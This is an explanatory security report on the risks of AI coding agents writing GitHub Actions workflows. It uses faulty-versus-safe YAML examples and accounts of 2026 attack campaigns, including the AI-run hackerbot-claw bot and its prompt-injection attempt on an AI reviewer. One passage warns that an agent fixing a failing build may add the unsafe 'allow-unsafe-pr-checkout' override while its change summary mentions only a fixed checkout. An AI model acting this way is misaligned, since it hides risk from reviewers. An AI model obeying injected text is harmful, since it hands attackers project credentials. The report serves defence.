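# Supply chain risks when AI agents write continuous integration pipelines

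## How a CI pipeline works and what its file controls

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing software each time someone changes its code. Continuous delivery (CD) also automates the release, packaging the software and sending it to users once the tests pass. Together, these automated steps form a CI/CD pipeline. A project usually describes its pipeline in a text file stored with the code. This file determines which commands run, when they run, and which passwords and access keys they can reach.

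AI coding agents now write and edit CI pipeline files. A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model and can read a project, change its files, run commands and submit the result as a proposed change. An agent can introduce bugs in ordinary code, but a mistake in a pipeline file can also let a stranger publish software in the project's name.

Agents make almost all of their recorded pipeline edits on GitHub Actions, the CI/CD service of the largest code-hosting site, GitHub. GitHub launched the service in November 2019. Within 18 months it had become the dominant CI/CD tool for projects on the site, according to *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026).

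### One workflow, line by line

GitHub stores a project in a repository, a folder of files with a full history of changes. Each YAML file in the repository's `.github/workflows` subfolder defines one workflow, GitHub's word for a pipeline. YAML is a plain-text format in which indentation shows what belongs to what. The workflow below, shortened and adapted from an example in GitHub's guide to publishing JavaScript packages, tests a package and uploads it to npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install code.

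```yaml
name: Publish package
on:
  release:
    types: [published]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
      - run: npm publish
        env:
          NODE_AUTH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}
```

The lines under `on` set the trigger, the event that starts the workflow. Here it is a new release. Other workflows start when someone pushes code, opens an issue or writes a comment, or at a fixed time of day. The trigger matters for security because it determines who can start the workflow. Only people with write access to the repository can publish a release. If the trigger were `issue_comment`, anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow on a public project.

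The file defines one job, `publish`, under `jobs`. A job is a series of steps that run on one machine, which GitHub calls a runner. With `runs-on: ubuntu-latest`, GitHub supplies a fresh Linux virtual machine as the runner, though a project can also connect its own machines. All the steps of a job share the runner and its files, so one step can build what the next one tests. But a malicious program in the `npm ci` step could also alter the files that `npm publish` uploads two steps later.

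A step can call an action with the keyword `uses`. An action is a reusable component, usually written by someone else. For example, GitHub maintains `actions/checkout`, which copies the project's code onto the runner. In `actions/checkout@v6`, the suffix `@v6` is a version label, and whoever controls the action can move that label to different code. A stricter practice, called pinning, is to name one exact commit (a recorded state of the code) by its hash, a long identifier that nobody can reassign. GitHub's published example uses labels, as many workflows do.

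The keyword `run` executes a script on the runner. `npm ci` installs every outside package the project depends on, and `npm test` runs whatever command the project lists under "test" in a separate file, `package.json`. The workflow file therefore contains only part of what the machine will execute. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's catalogue entry *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* distinguishes attackers who change the pipeline file from those who change the scripts, makefiles or unit tests it refers to. A reviewer who reads only the workflow file will miss the second kind of change.

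The last line contains an expression, the part between `${{` and `}}`. GitHub replaces an expression with its value before the runner sees the line. In this case the value is a secret, a credential that the project's owners have stored in the repository's settings so that it need not appear in the file. `NPM_TOKEN` is the key that lets its holder publish the package. Because `env` stands under the final step alone, only that step receives the key as a variable. (The example assumes that the repository already has a small settings file telling npm where to find it; GitHub's longer version calls another action to create one.)

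Expressions can also fetch text from outside the project, such as the title of a proposed change. Putting such an expression in a `run` script creates a workflow injection, in which the outsider's text becomes part of the command. Passing the text through `env`, as the example does with its secret, prevents this.

### The credential that the file never mentions

The job above holds another credential that the file does not name. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a `GITHUB_TOKEN` that lets the job act on the repository. According to GitHub, the token works only on the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends, with a limit of six hours on GitHub's own runners. An action can read the token even if the workflow's author has not passed it along.

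The `permissions` lines control what the token can do. The author can set `read`, `write` or `none` for each of more than a dozen areas, including code, issues, packages and deployments. A job with `contents: read` can fetch the code, and `contents: write` also lets it create a release. Once any permission is set, GitHub changes every permission the file leaves out to `none`, so the two lines in the example shut the token out of issues, packages and every other area they don't list.

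If a workflow file doesn't set the token's permissions, the token gets the default chosen by the repository or its parent organisation, which may allow writing. A reviewer who only looks for bad lines in an agent's new workflow will miss this problem, because it comes from missing lines.

### Forks and pull requests

Most contributors to an open-source project cannot change its repository directly. They make their own copy, called a fork, and edit that. They then open a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to merge the edit into the original. Maintainers want the tests to run before they decide, and running the tests executes a stranger's code on the project's runner.

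GitHub's defaults limit the damage. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, the runner for an ordinary `pull_request` trigger receives a read-only `GITHUB_TOKEN` and none of the repository's other secrets. A maintainer may also have to approve the run if the contributor is new. An administrator can switch off the read-only limit on the token.

The `pull_request_target` trigger runs the workflow from the project's main branch, with access to secrets and a token that can write, even when the pull request comes from a fork. GitHub made it for chores such as labelling or commenting on outsiders' pull requests, which need write access but don't need to run outside code. According to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026), the danger arises when maintainers treat it as a normal test trigger and let the job run the contributor's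 code. A privileged trigger is any trigger that an outsider can set off and that still runs with the repository's token and secrets.

A project's own coding agent often works on a branch (a parallel line of changes) inside the repository, so the protections for forks do not apply to its pull request and the job can receive secrets. The `pull_request` trigger also takes its files, including the workflow file, from the proposed merge. An agent's edit to such a workflow can therefore run with the project's credentials before anyone has approved it. However, if a workflow opens the pull request with its own `GITHUB_TOKEN`, GitHub requires a person with write access to approve the runs first.

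### Why the pipeline is part of the supply chain

A program's supply chain is everything that goes into it before it reaches the user: its own code, other people's packages, the build tools and the machines that assemble the result. The pipeline sits near the end of that chain and holds the publishing key. An attacker who controls the job in the example can reach users without breaking into their computers, because users will install the next version themselves.

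Attackers were targeting build systems well before coding agents existed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security faults, cites the compromise of SolarWinds' build system, which spread malware to as many as 18,000 customers. It also cites the breach at Codecov, where attackers stole secrets from thousands of build pipelines. More recently, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reported that 59% of the machines compromised in one early wave of supply chain attacks were CI/CD runners.

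Faulty workflows are also common. Datadog found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow that was open to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. In that figure, a company with one bad workflow among hundreds counts the same as one whose workflows are all faulty, and Datadog sells a product that detects these problems. Even so, agents learned to write workflows from public code that contains many bad examples.

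### How an agent comes to write a workflow

People usually ask the agent for something practical, such as running the tests on every pull request, repairing a failing build, or publishing to npm when a release is tagged. They seldom mention security. The agent reads the repository, creates or edits a file in the workflows folder, and opens a pull request, and the existing checks run. Then a maintainer approves the change, a second AI tool reviews it, or a rule merges it automatically once the checks have passed. From then on, the workflow runs whenever its trigger fires, even long after the agent has finished.

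These edits add to many other small ones. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues followed workflow files in more than 49,000 repositories up to August 2025. A typical repository had three such files, developers changed 7.3% of all workflow files in any given week, and about three-quarters of the edits contained a single change. They found no conclusive evidence that AI coding tools had changed how often people create or maintain workflows. However, their data end before the much more capable agents of 2026, and a steady rate of edits doesn't show whether people or AI agents wrote them.

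Researchers were asking whether language models write safe workflows even before agents could do the whole task alone. *On the effectiveness of Large Language Models for GitHub Workflows* (Zhang, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two open models and found that they could produce workflows with code injection faults. The models were also likely to produce syntax errors when given detailed instructions. A syntax error stops the workflow, but a workflow with an injection fault runs normally and passes its tests. All three models are long out of date, so the study matters mainly as the start of this line of work.

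### Three situations that reports mix

News about AI and pipelines can refer to quite different events. This report covers the case where an agent writes the pipeline. The danger is in the resulting file, which an attacker can exploit with or without AI.

Sometimes the agent runs inside the pipeline instead. For example, a workflow may start an AI system whenever a user opens an issue, and the system reads the issue and replies. Such a workflow risks prompt injection even if a person wrote it and the YAML has no faults. In prompt injection, an outsider writes text that makes the AI system follow the outsider's instructions while it has access to the job's credentials. GitHub has its own product for such workflows, which by default blocks them from running on pull requests from forks, according to GitHub's documentation page *Fork Support*.

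In other reports, the attacker uses the AI. Datadog describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-run campaign that searched for workflows with injection faults and, according to the security firm StepSecurity, executed code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. It also targeted one of Datadog's repositories, where existing controls stopped the attempt. The same article lists the attack on the build tool Nx. Datadog does not say in either entry who wrote the vulnerable workflows, so hackerbot-claw's success is evidence about attackers' tools and the number of faulty files, but not about the quality of the workflows that agents write.

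These situations can occur together in one repository. An agent may write a workflow that starts another agent, and an attacker's agent may be the first to find a flaw in that workflow.

### The classes of fault

*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) sorts the 83 detection rules of nine scanning tools into ten kinds of weakness. Most rows below follow that classification. The right-hand column gives the closest entry in OWASP's *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks*. Some matches are loose because the OWASP list dates from October 2022 and covers whole organisations as well as single files. For instance, Palo Alto Networks explains OWASP's "flow control" as the enforcement of reviews and approvals on the way to release, which has little to do with program logic.

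| Fault class | What goes wrong | Closest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow injection | Text that an outsider wrote becomes part of a command | CICD-SEC-4, Poisoned Pipeline Execution |
| Misused privileged trigger | An outsider starts a job that holds secrets, and the job runs the outsider's code | CICD-SEC-4 |
| Excessive permissions | The job's token can change more than the job requires | CICD-SEC-5, Insufficient Pipeline-Based Access Controls |
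| Exposed secret | A credential reaches a log, or code that has no need of it | CICD-SEC-6, Insufficient Credential Hygiene |
| Unpinned action or package | The code behind a name changes, and the workflow runs the new code | CICD-SEC-3, Dependency Chain Abuse |
| Known vulnerable component | The workflow calls a version with a published flaw | CICD-SEC-3 |
| Unchecked artifact or cache | A job trusts stored files that someone could have altered | CICD-SEC-9, Improper Artifact Integrity Validation |
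| Faulty condition | A test meant to hold a job back comes out true every time | CICD-SEC-1, Insufficient Flow Control Mechanisms (loose match) |
| Unreviewed change | An edit to a workflow takes effect without a second person's approval | CICD-SEC-1 |
| Prompt injection | Outside text steers an AI agent that runs inside the job | No entry of its own; nearest is CICD-SEC-4 |

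## Checking what starts a workflow and what outside text reaches it

A reviewer of an agent-written workflow can start with the lines under `on`, which determine whether a stranger can start the job. The reviewer then needs to find every place where the job uses files or text from a stranger. Attackers exploited both triggers and outside input many times in 2026, and GitHub changed several of its defaults over the same months.

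### Whose code runs, and with which rights

On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can set off the five triggers below. The table describes a run started by an outsider, meaning someone without write access.

| Trigger | How an outsider starts it | Source of the workflow file | What the job holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | Opens or updates a pull request from a fork | The proposed merge, so the outsider can change it | A read-only token and no other secrets |
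| `pull_request_target` | Opens or updates a pull request from a fork | The project's default branch | The project's token and secrets |
| `issues` | Opens or edits an issue | The default branch | The project's token and secrets |
| `issue_comment` | Comments on an issue or a pull request | The default branch | The project's token and secrets |
| `workflow_run` | Starts a different workflow, and this one follows it | The default branch | The project's token and secrets |

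The `pull_request` trigger is the safest of the five, even though an outsider can rewrite the whole workflow. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the workflow gets a read-only token and no secrets because the outsider controls the code. Most such jobs can do nothing worse than waste computing time, and GitHub's approval rules for forks limit that too.

With the other four triggers, the workflow file comes from the default branch, usually called `main`, which outsiders cannot edit. GitHub therefore gives the job the project's own credentials, including a token that the `permissions` lines can restrict. The job stays safe as long as every step runs only the project's code and treats everything from outside as data.

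An `issues` workflow seldom involves a contributor's code, because an issue is only text, so the danger is in how the job handles the title and body. An `issue_comment` workflow can be exposed to both a contributor's text and their code. Some projects let maintainers run commands by commenting, such as a request to run the slow tests, and the workflow then fetches the pull request and runs its code. But the trigger fires for everyone's comments, so the workflow has to check who wrote the comment before it does anything else.

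People easily overlook the `workflow_run` trigger because outsiders don't start it directly. It starts a workflow when another one starts or finishes, and that earlier workflow may have run a stranger's pull request without any privileges. If the earlier workflow stored an artifact (a file kept for later jobs), the new one may download it while it has access to the project's secrets. GitHub advises treating such artifacts as untrusted data because their contents can come from a fork.

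### What pull_request_target is for

GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020, according to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026). Its clearest legitimate uses are still labelling, sorting and posting a status, because these jobs read only the pull request's number or its list of changed files.

The trouble starts when maintainers want to run tests with it. A project's tests may need a password, for example to download packages from a private registry, and so they fail on every pull request from a fork. Someone who asks an agent to make those tests pass has asked for a stranger's code and the project's secrets in the same job. Changing the trigger and telling the checkout action to fetch the contributor's version will do it:

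```yaml
# Faulty: a stranger's code runs with the project's credentials
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the contributor's version
        uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - run: make test

# Safe: the same tests run with a read-only token and no secrets
on: pull_request
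jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: make test
```

In the faulty version, the `ref` line selects the head of the pull request, the newest commit on the contributor's branch. Fetching those files does no harm by itself, but `make test` then follows instructions in a file called a Makefile, which the contributor may have rewritten. Security researchers call this pattern a "pwn request". Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security engineers at the Python Software Foundation, who warn that the unsafe version "is one line away from the safe one".

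Such a job can be unsafe even without a test command. GitHub points out that installing packages, building, or loading a configuration file can also execute code from the pull request. In many JavaScript projects, for example, the configuration file for the linter, which checks code style, is itself a program. The job may also fetch the code with a script that calls `git fetch` or GitHub's command-line tool, instead of the checkout action a reviewer expects to see.

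Some jobs need both the contributor's code and elevated rights. GitHub's examples are authenticated checks on the proposed changes and coverage reports that depend on a private registry. The workflow's author can often split such a job in two. An ordinary `pull_request` workflow runs the code and saves the results, and a second, privileged workflow reads them and posts a comment. The split protects the project only if the second workflow never executes what the first one saved.

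For the remaining cases, Datadog Security Labs suggests a weaker safeguard, running the job only after someone with write access has applied a particular label to the pull request. Datadog calls this "not foolproof". The label stays in place when the contributor adds more commits, so a workflow that also starts on new commits may run code nobody has looked at.

### How a title becomes part of a script

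Workflow injection doesn't require the contributor's code. Suppose an agent writes a step that logs the title of each new pull request. The first version below is vulnerable to injection, and the second logs the title safely.

```yaml
# Faulty: GitHub pastes the title into the script
- run: echo "Checking ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"

# Safe: the shell reads the title from a variable
- env:
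    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: echo "Checking $TITLE"
```

The faulty line fails because of the order of events:

1. Someone opens a pull request, and GitHub records its details, including the title, in a data structure called `github.event`.
2. When the job reaches the step, GitHub's software finds the expression between `${{` and `}}` and puts the title in its place.
3. The software saves the resulting text as a script and starts the shell, the program that reads and executes commands.
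4. The shell reads the script from the top. Nothing in the script marks which characters the workflow's author typed and which came from the stranger, so the shell executes any command it finds there.

In the safe version, GitHub still replaces the expression, but it puts the result in an environment variable, a named value that the shell can look up. The script contains only the variable's name, `$TITLE`. The shell works out where each command begins and ends before it fetches the value, so it prints the title as plain text whatever the title contains.

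The quotation marks around the title in the faulty line don't help. They are part of the same script as the title, so a title containing a matching quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the shell reads the rest as commands. Single quotation marks fail in the same way. Inside double quotation marks, the shell also runs certain embedded commands even if the title never closes the quotation. In the safe version, the quotation marks around `$TITLE` only keep the shell from splitting the value at its spaces.

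The repair fails if an author defines `TITLE` under `env` but then writes the expression `${{ env.TITLE }}` in the script, because GitHub still pastes the title into the text before the shell starts, as in the faulty line. Passing the variable to a command that executes its input, such as `eval`, also undoes the repair. Reviewers should therefore look for `${{` inside the `run` script, and should not take an `env` block as proof that the script is safe.

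Besides titles, outsiders write comments, commit messages, and the bodies of issues and pull requests, and they choose the names of branches and files. An expression that fetches a pull request's number or a commit's hash isn't a concern, because GitHub assigns the number and Git computes the hash. Branch names deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Git doesn't allow spaces in them, but attackers have written working commands without spaces.

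The same fault occurs outside shell scripts. The action `actions/github-script` takes JavaScript as its input, and an expression inside that JavaScript becomes code too. Datadog recommends instead passing the title to a small JavaScript action as a named input, which the action reads as a string. Robinson (2026), in the Open Source Security Foundation advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, also recommends environment variables and adds that a project should check the values before using them. For example, a step that expects a version number can reject any value containing characters that don't belong in one.

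Houwing dates GitHub's explanation of the fault to 2021 and notes that researchers at Purdue University and North Carolina State University found it in many open-source workflows in 2023. In December 2024 attackers used it against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. They opened a pull request from a branch with a malicious name, and a workflow pasted the name into a command. The attackers went on to publish four releases that contained a cryptocurrency miner. The project's release workflow built the first two from a build cache that the attackers had altered. The attackers uploaded the other two themselves, using a still-valid token for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

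### Conditions that are always true

Many workflows with a privileged trigger contain a condition to keep strangers out. GitHub skips a job or step if the condition on its `if` line is false. Robinson recommends using such a condition to check `author_association`, a field in which GitHub records how the author of a comment or pull request is connected to the project. Both conditions below appear to admit only the owner.

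```yaml
# Faulty: always true, so the job runs for everyone
if: |
  ${{ github.event.comment.author_association == 'OWNER' }}

# Safe: false for everyone except the owner
if: github.event.comment.author_association == 'OWNER'
```

The difference is the vertical bar, which starts a block of text that can span several lines. YAML keeps the line break at the end of the block. GitHub evaluates the expression to `false` for a stranger, but the line break after it makes the result text instead of a yes-or-no value, and GitHub treats any non-empty text as true.

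Any stray character outside the `${{` and `}}` has the same effect. The most natural way to make this mistake is to wrap two tests in separate pairs of markers and join them with `&&`. The whole line then becomes text, and the job runs even when both tests fail. The simplest fix is to leave the markers out, because GitHub treats everything after `if:` as an expression anyway.

Ordinary testing won't find this fault. Maintainers are authorised users, so the job runs as expected when a maintainer, or an agent using a maintainer's account, tests the workflow. The fault shows up only when a comment comes from an account that the condition should block, and few people check that a job doesn't start when it shouldn't.

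Another version involves two jobs. The first checks the user's rights. The second lists the first under `needs`, so it normally waits for the check and is skipped if the check fails. If the second job also has the condition `always()`, it runs even if the check fails. Authors add `always()` to other jobs for good reasons, such as saving a test report after the tests fail.

Some conditions work as written but still admit too many people. The `CONTRIBUTOR` value in `author_association` covers anyone who has had a commit accepted before, even one that only corrected a spelling mistake. A project that wants to admit only its own people should list `OWNER`, `MEMBER` and `COLLABORATOR`.

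### How attackers used these faults in 2026

An account called hackerbot-claw appeared on GitHub on 20 February 2026. According to the cloud security company Orca Security, it scanned the workflow files of public repositories for `pull_request_target`, checkouts of outside code and tokens with excessive permissions, then opened pull requests against the projects it had picked. Sharma (2026), writing for StepSecurity, describes an autonomous bot that used five techniques. The table uses Orca's list of targets and adds results from other reports where available.

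| Repository | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `microsoft/ai-discovery-agent` | A branch name that reached a script | Unconfirmed |
| `DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner` | A file name that reached a script | Disputed |
| `avelino/awesome-go` | `pull_request_target` with outside code | Code ran, and the attacker took a token that could push commits |
| `project-akri/akri` | A script altered in the pull request | Code ran |
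| `ambient-code/platform` | Prompt injection against an AI reviewer | The attempt failed |
| `aquasecurity/trivy` | `pull_request_target` with outside code | Code ran, and the attacker took over the repository |
| `RustPython/RustPython` | A branch name | No result in Orca's account |

Trivy, a widely used tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities, suffered the most damage. The attacker obtained a personal access token, a credential that belongs to a user account and so remains valid after the job ends. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attacker used it to push commits 19 minutes after the malicious step ran, then made the repository private and deleted 178 releases. The project also lost more than 32,000 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users use to rate projects. In March, other attackers published tampered Trivy releases. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in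 GitHub Actions across an organization*, cite StepSecurity's finding that this second compromise stemmed from the same kind of `pull_request_target` workflow, exploited three weeks earlier.

The awesome-go attack took more patience. InfoQ reports that the attacker revised the malicious code over 18 hours until it delivered the token, which could also merge pull requests. A maintainer who read the logs during that time could have noticed the failed attempts.

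In the Microsoft case, the AI security firm Pillar Security found that one part of the workflow saved a piece of outside text, the branch name, to an artifact, and another part later pasted it into a command. A reviewer who checks only for `github.event` inside `run` scripts would miss that. Reviewers have to follow the value from where the workflow first reads it, through any file or artifact, to where it is used.

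Reports differ on how many of the campaign's attacks succeeded. Sharma counts code execution in at least four of seven targets. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirms it in three of six projects (Trivy, awesome-go and Akri). The difference probably comes from cases like Microsoft's, where nobody has established whether the injected command ran. Orca counts Datadog's repository as exploited, although Datadog reports that its controls held. InfoQ adds that Datadog deployed emergency fixes within nine hours, so the workflow needed repair even by the company's own account.

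Both success rates are high, but neither estimates how many workflows are vulnerable, because the bot chose its targets after looking for faults.

The next campaign, prt-scan, began on 11 March 2026, according to HEAL Security's *New GitHub Actions Attack Chain Uses Fake CI Updates to Exfiltrate Secrets*. The attacker used six GitHub accounts to open more than 500 pull requests, starting with small repositories and targeting workflows that misuse `pull_request_target`. Every pull request had the same title, which presented it as a routine update to the build configuration. Projects that receive many small pipeline edits from coding agents see titles like that every week. The title doesn't affect the technical attack, since the vulnerable job starts as soon as the pull request opens, but it makes the pull request less likely to attract attention afterwards.

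A third campaign, in September, used only text. Researchers at the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments on 61 public repositories, including Trivy again, the machine-learning tool MLflow and GitHub's own documentation. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises their findings from a report in The Register. The attacker posted 77 of the 83 within 43 minutes on 1 September and the rest in the next two minutes.

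Each post hid a command inside an HTML comment, which web pages don't display. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser saw nothing odd, but a workflow receives the raw text. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a real history of development work, and Radware thinks the attacker had probably hijacked them. Its researchers found the campaign while studying prompt injection, although these commands targeted the shell, not an AI model.

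Radware examined logs from real workflow runs and found evidence that the command had run in two cases. It could not tell whether the attacker gained write access or altered any code. Two cases out of 83 posts is a low rate, far below hackerbot-claw's, as one would expect from an attacker who seems not to have selected for vulnerable workflows. The true number could be higher, since Radware counted only the runs for which it found evidence. Most of the repositories have since closed the hole or fixed the workflow, according to The Register, but Radware couldn't confirm that all of them had.

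Large organisations have the same faults. *A free GitHub account was all it took*, from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, describes findings that researchers disclosed in June 2026. Workflows at Microsoft, Google and the Apache project never checked who had written a title or comment, so an outsider could use one to run code. One workflow exposed a non-expiring key for Microsoft's Azure Sentinel repository, and another gave control of a Google Cloud project. At Apache Doris, a database, a single comment on a pull request could extract credentials.

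### What GitHub has changed

GitHub's first correction closed off attacks through old branches. Previously, a `pull_request_target` run took its workflow file from the pull request's target branch, which the contributor could choose. A project that had fixed its workflow on `main` could therefore still be attacked through an old branch that held the faulty version. Since 8 December 2025, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the workflow file and the commit that the checkout action fetches by default have always come from the default branch.

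The same update changed the rules for environments, GitHub's name for deployment targets that can have their own secrets. A project can restrict an environment to certain branches. For pull requests, GitHub used to check that restriction against the name of the contributor's branch, a name the contributor chooses. GitHub now checks it against the reference on which the workflow runs.

In June 2026 GitHub changed the checkout action so that version 7 stops with an error when a `pull_request_target` workflow tries to check out the code of a pull request from a fork (GitHub, 2026). It does the same in a `workflow_run` workflow if a pull request event triggered the earlier run. The faulty example above now fails at its checkout step.

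GitHub also extended the change to older versions of the action that it still supports. It planned to do this on 16 July, and the newsletter Main Branch reports that it happened on 20 July. Workflows that refer to the action by a movable label such as `@v4` received the protection without an edit, but those that pin it did not. Projects that followed this stricter practice therefore need to update by hand or through a tool that proposes updates.

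A workflow author can override the error by adding `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true` to the step. GitHub chose the name so that reviewers and scanners would spot it. The line deserves particular attention in an agent's pull request, because an agent told to repair a failing build can add it to get the job running again, and the summary of the change may mention only a fixed checkout.

GitHub's largest change restricts what can start a workflow. In June it released a preview of workflow execution protections, rules that GitHub applies before any run begins. According to GitHub (2026), administrators can specify which events, people and programs may start workflows. The rules can cover Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, so a project can let an agent contribute code without letting it start a pipeline.

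These rules let GitHub block the trigger by default. GitHub moved the start of enforcement from 2 November to 2 December and scheduled two-hour trial blocks on 9 and 16 November (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). During the trials, a blocked workflow appeared as a failed run with an error message. The default block covers public repositories without their own event policy, and a project that depends on the trigger can allow it for specific workflow files.

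The repository's settings, which are outside the workflow file, control whether the trigger is allowed, so an agent that can only edit files cannot unblock it. The agent can, however, write the checkout override into the workflow file.

Fiedler and Larson went further than the default by removing the dangerous triggers from the Python Software Foundation's three GitHub organisations and then enforcing policies against them. On GitHub's paid Team and Enterprise plans, one policy covers every repository, while projects on the free plan must set it for each one. Fiedler and Larson advise checking what a policy would block before switching it on, which GitHub's evaluation mode makes possible.

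### Faults that the new defaults leave open

The default block does not apply to private and internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. Fewer strangers can reach those repositories, but a contractor or someone using a stolen employee account may be able to open a pull request there.

The checkout protection applies only when the checkout action fetches code from a fork's pull request. GitHub lists the cases it doesn't cover. A script can still fetch the same code with `git` or GitHub's command-line tool, and the action can still fetch code from an unrelated third-party repository. An `issue_comment` workflow that checks out a pull request isn't covered either, so the comment-driven test commands that many projects use remain unprotected. A `workflow_run` job can still download and run an artifact that a stranger's code produced.

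None of the changes alters how GitHub fills in expressions, so a title, comment or branch name still becomes part of the script if the workflow's author puts it there. The default block doesn't apply to workflows that start on `issues` or `issue_comment`, and much of the September campaign used such events. An `if` condition that is always true also behaves as before, so a workflow that relies on one to screen comments will run for every GitHub account until somebody edits that line.

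## Checking what a job can reach: tokens, secrets, caches and artifacts

Even if a workflow's triggers and scripts look safe, a reviewer should assume that someone will take over one of its jobs, perhaps through an unnoticed injection or a package that has turned malicious, and check what that person could reach. The job may hold a `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a stored publishing key or an identity that other services trust. It may also write files that a more privileged workflow reads later.

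GitHub reports that over the past year attackers have focused on stealing secrets such as API keys, which let them publish malicious packages from their own machines and break into more projects. Many of these attacks begin with a compromised workflow.

### Where the token's permissions come from

An author can put a `permissions` block at the top of a workflow, where it covers every job, or inside a single job. A block inside a job replaces the one at the top. If the top grants `contents: read` and a job sets only `issues: write`, that job's token has no access to the code. (On a public repository the job can still download the code, as any visitor can.)

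The strictest way to start a workflow is with `permissions: {}`, which removes all permissions, so each job must list the ones it needs. Any job an agent adds later starts with none. The sample workflow in Scientific Python's guide for package developers begins this way.

Without a `permissions` block, a job gets the repository's default access. When GitHub introduced the `permissions` key, administrators could choose either read and write access to everything, which was the default at the time, or read access to the repository's contents (GitHub, 2021). Most projects evidently kept the broad setting. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of workflows had more access than they needed.

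In February 2023 GitHub (2023) made the read-only token the default, but only for new enterprises, new organisations outside an enterprise, and new repositories on personal accounts. Existing enterprises, organisations and repositories kept their settings. A new repository inside an organisation inherits the organisation's setting, so one created today in an organisation from 2019 may still give every job a token with write access.

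The workflow file doesn't show which default token permissions apply. If an agent copies a workflow without a `permissions` block from a recent project into an old one, the job can get a much more powerful token. A deleted `permissions` block therefore deserves as much attention in review as an added `write` permission.

Moazen and colleagues rated what an attacker could do with each permission on a public repository. The table gives a selection.

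| Permission | What write access allows an attacker to do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| `contents` | Change the code or insert a backdoor | Critical |
| `deployments` | Start or alter deployments | Critical |
| `packages` | Publish or replace packages | High |
| `pull-requests` | Open or merge malicious pull requests | High |
| `actions` | Interfere with workflows and gain further rights | High |
| `security-events` | Hide vulnerability alerts | High |
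| `checks`, `statuses` | Fake the results of tests | Medium |
| `issues` | Post spam or misleading messages | Low |

Most read permissions are rated low risk because anyone can read a public repository. In a private one, an attacker needs only `contents: read` to steal the source code.

### Narrowing one token for three jobs

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent for a workflow that starts when someone tags a new version. It should run the tests, create a release on GitHub if they pass, and open an issue if they fail. The agent's first attempt stops with an error because the token may not create releases. One added line fixes the error:

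```yaml
# Faulty: all three jobs can write to almost everything
permissions: write-all
```

The workflow now works, and nothing in its logs suggests a problem. But each job needs something different:

```yaml
# Safe: every job starts with nothing and lists what it needs
name: Release
on:
  push:
    tags: ['v*']
permissions: {}
jobs:
  test:
    permissions:
      contents: read
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
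    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
  release:
    needs: test
    permissions:
      contents: write
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: gh release create "$GITHUB_REF_NAME" --generate-notes
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
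  report:
    needs: test
    if: failure()
    permissions:
      issues: write
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: gh issue create --title "Release tests failed" --body "See the log."
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
```

The `test` job is the most likely to run hostile code, because `npm ci` installs outside packages, some of which run scripts during installation. With `write-all`, such a script could push a commit or replace a release. In the safe version, the job's token can only read the code. The line `persist-credentials: false` also stops the checkout action from leaving the token on the runner's disk, where it would otherwise stay for later Git commands to use.

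The `release` job still has a powerful token. GitHub offers no permission for releases alone, so `contents: write` also allows commits to any branch that the repository's rules don't protect. The job therefore runs a single command with GitHub's own tool and installs nothing. Someone who took over the `report` job could post and edit issues but couldn't change the software.

freeCodeCamp works through a similar exercise and lists some drawbacks. A workflow that does many things may need splitting into several jobs before anyone can narrow its token, and the work feels slower at first. If an outside action wants more access than expected, the tutorial advises reviewing the action itself.

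### Tools that work out the permissions

Finding the smallest set of permissions by hand takes trial and error. GitHub explains that complex workflows call many actions and take different paths on success and failure, so an author can easily miss a permission and break the pipeline. GitHub has published a monitor that records which permissions a job uses while it runs, and an advisor that uses this record to recommend permissions.

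Even a perfect permission recommendation applies to every step in a job. Moazen and colleagues give the example of a job that checks the formatting of a project's documentation. Its three steps download the code, list the files that a pull request changes, and post comments on the pull request. Only the last step needs `pull-requests: write`, but GitHub grants it to all three. An attacker who compromised the action that lists files could therefore use it to approve pull requests.

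To see how common this is, the team looked up the permissions each action needs in a public list kept by StepSecurity. They counted a job as overprivileged if one step would hold a permission that only another step needs. By that measure, 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from the most-starred repositories were overprivileged, even assuming that each author had set the job's permissions block as tightly as GitHub allows.

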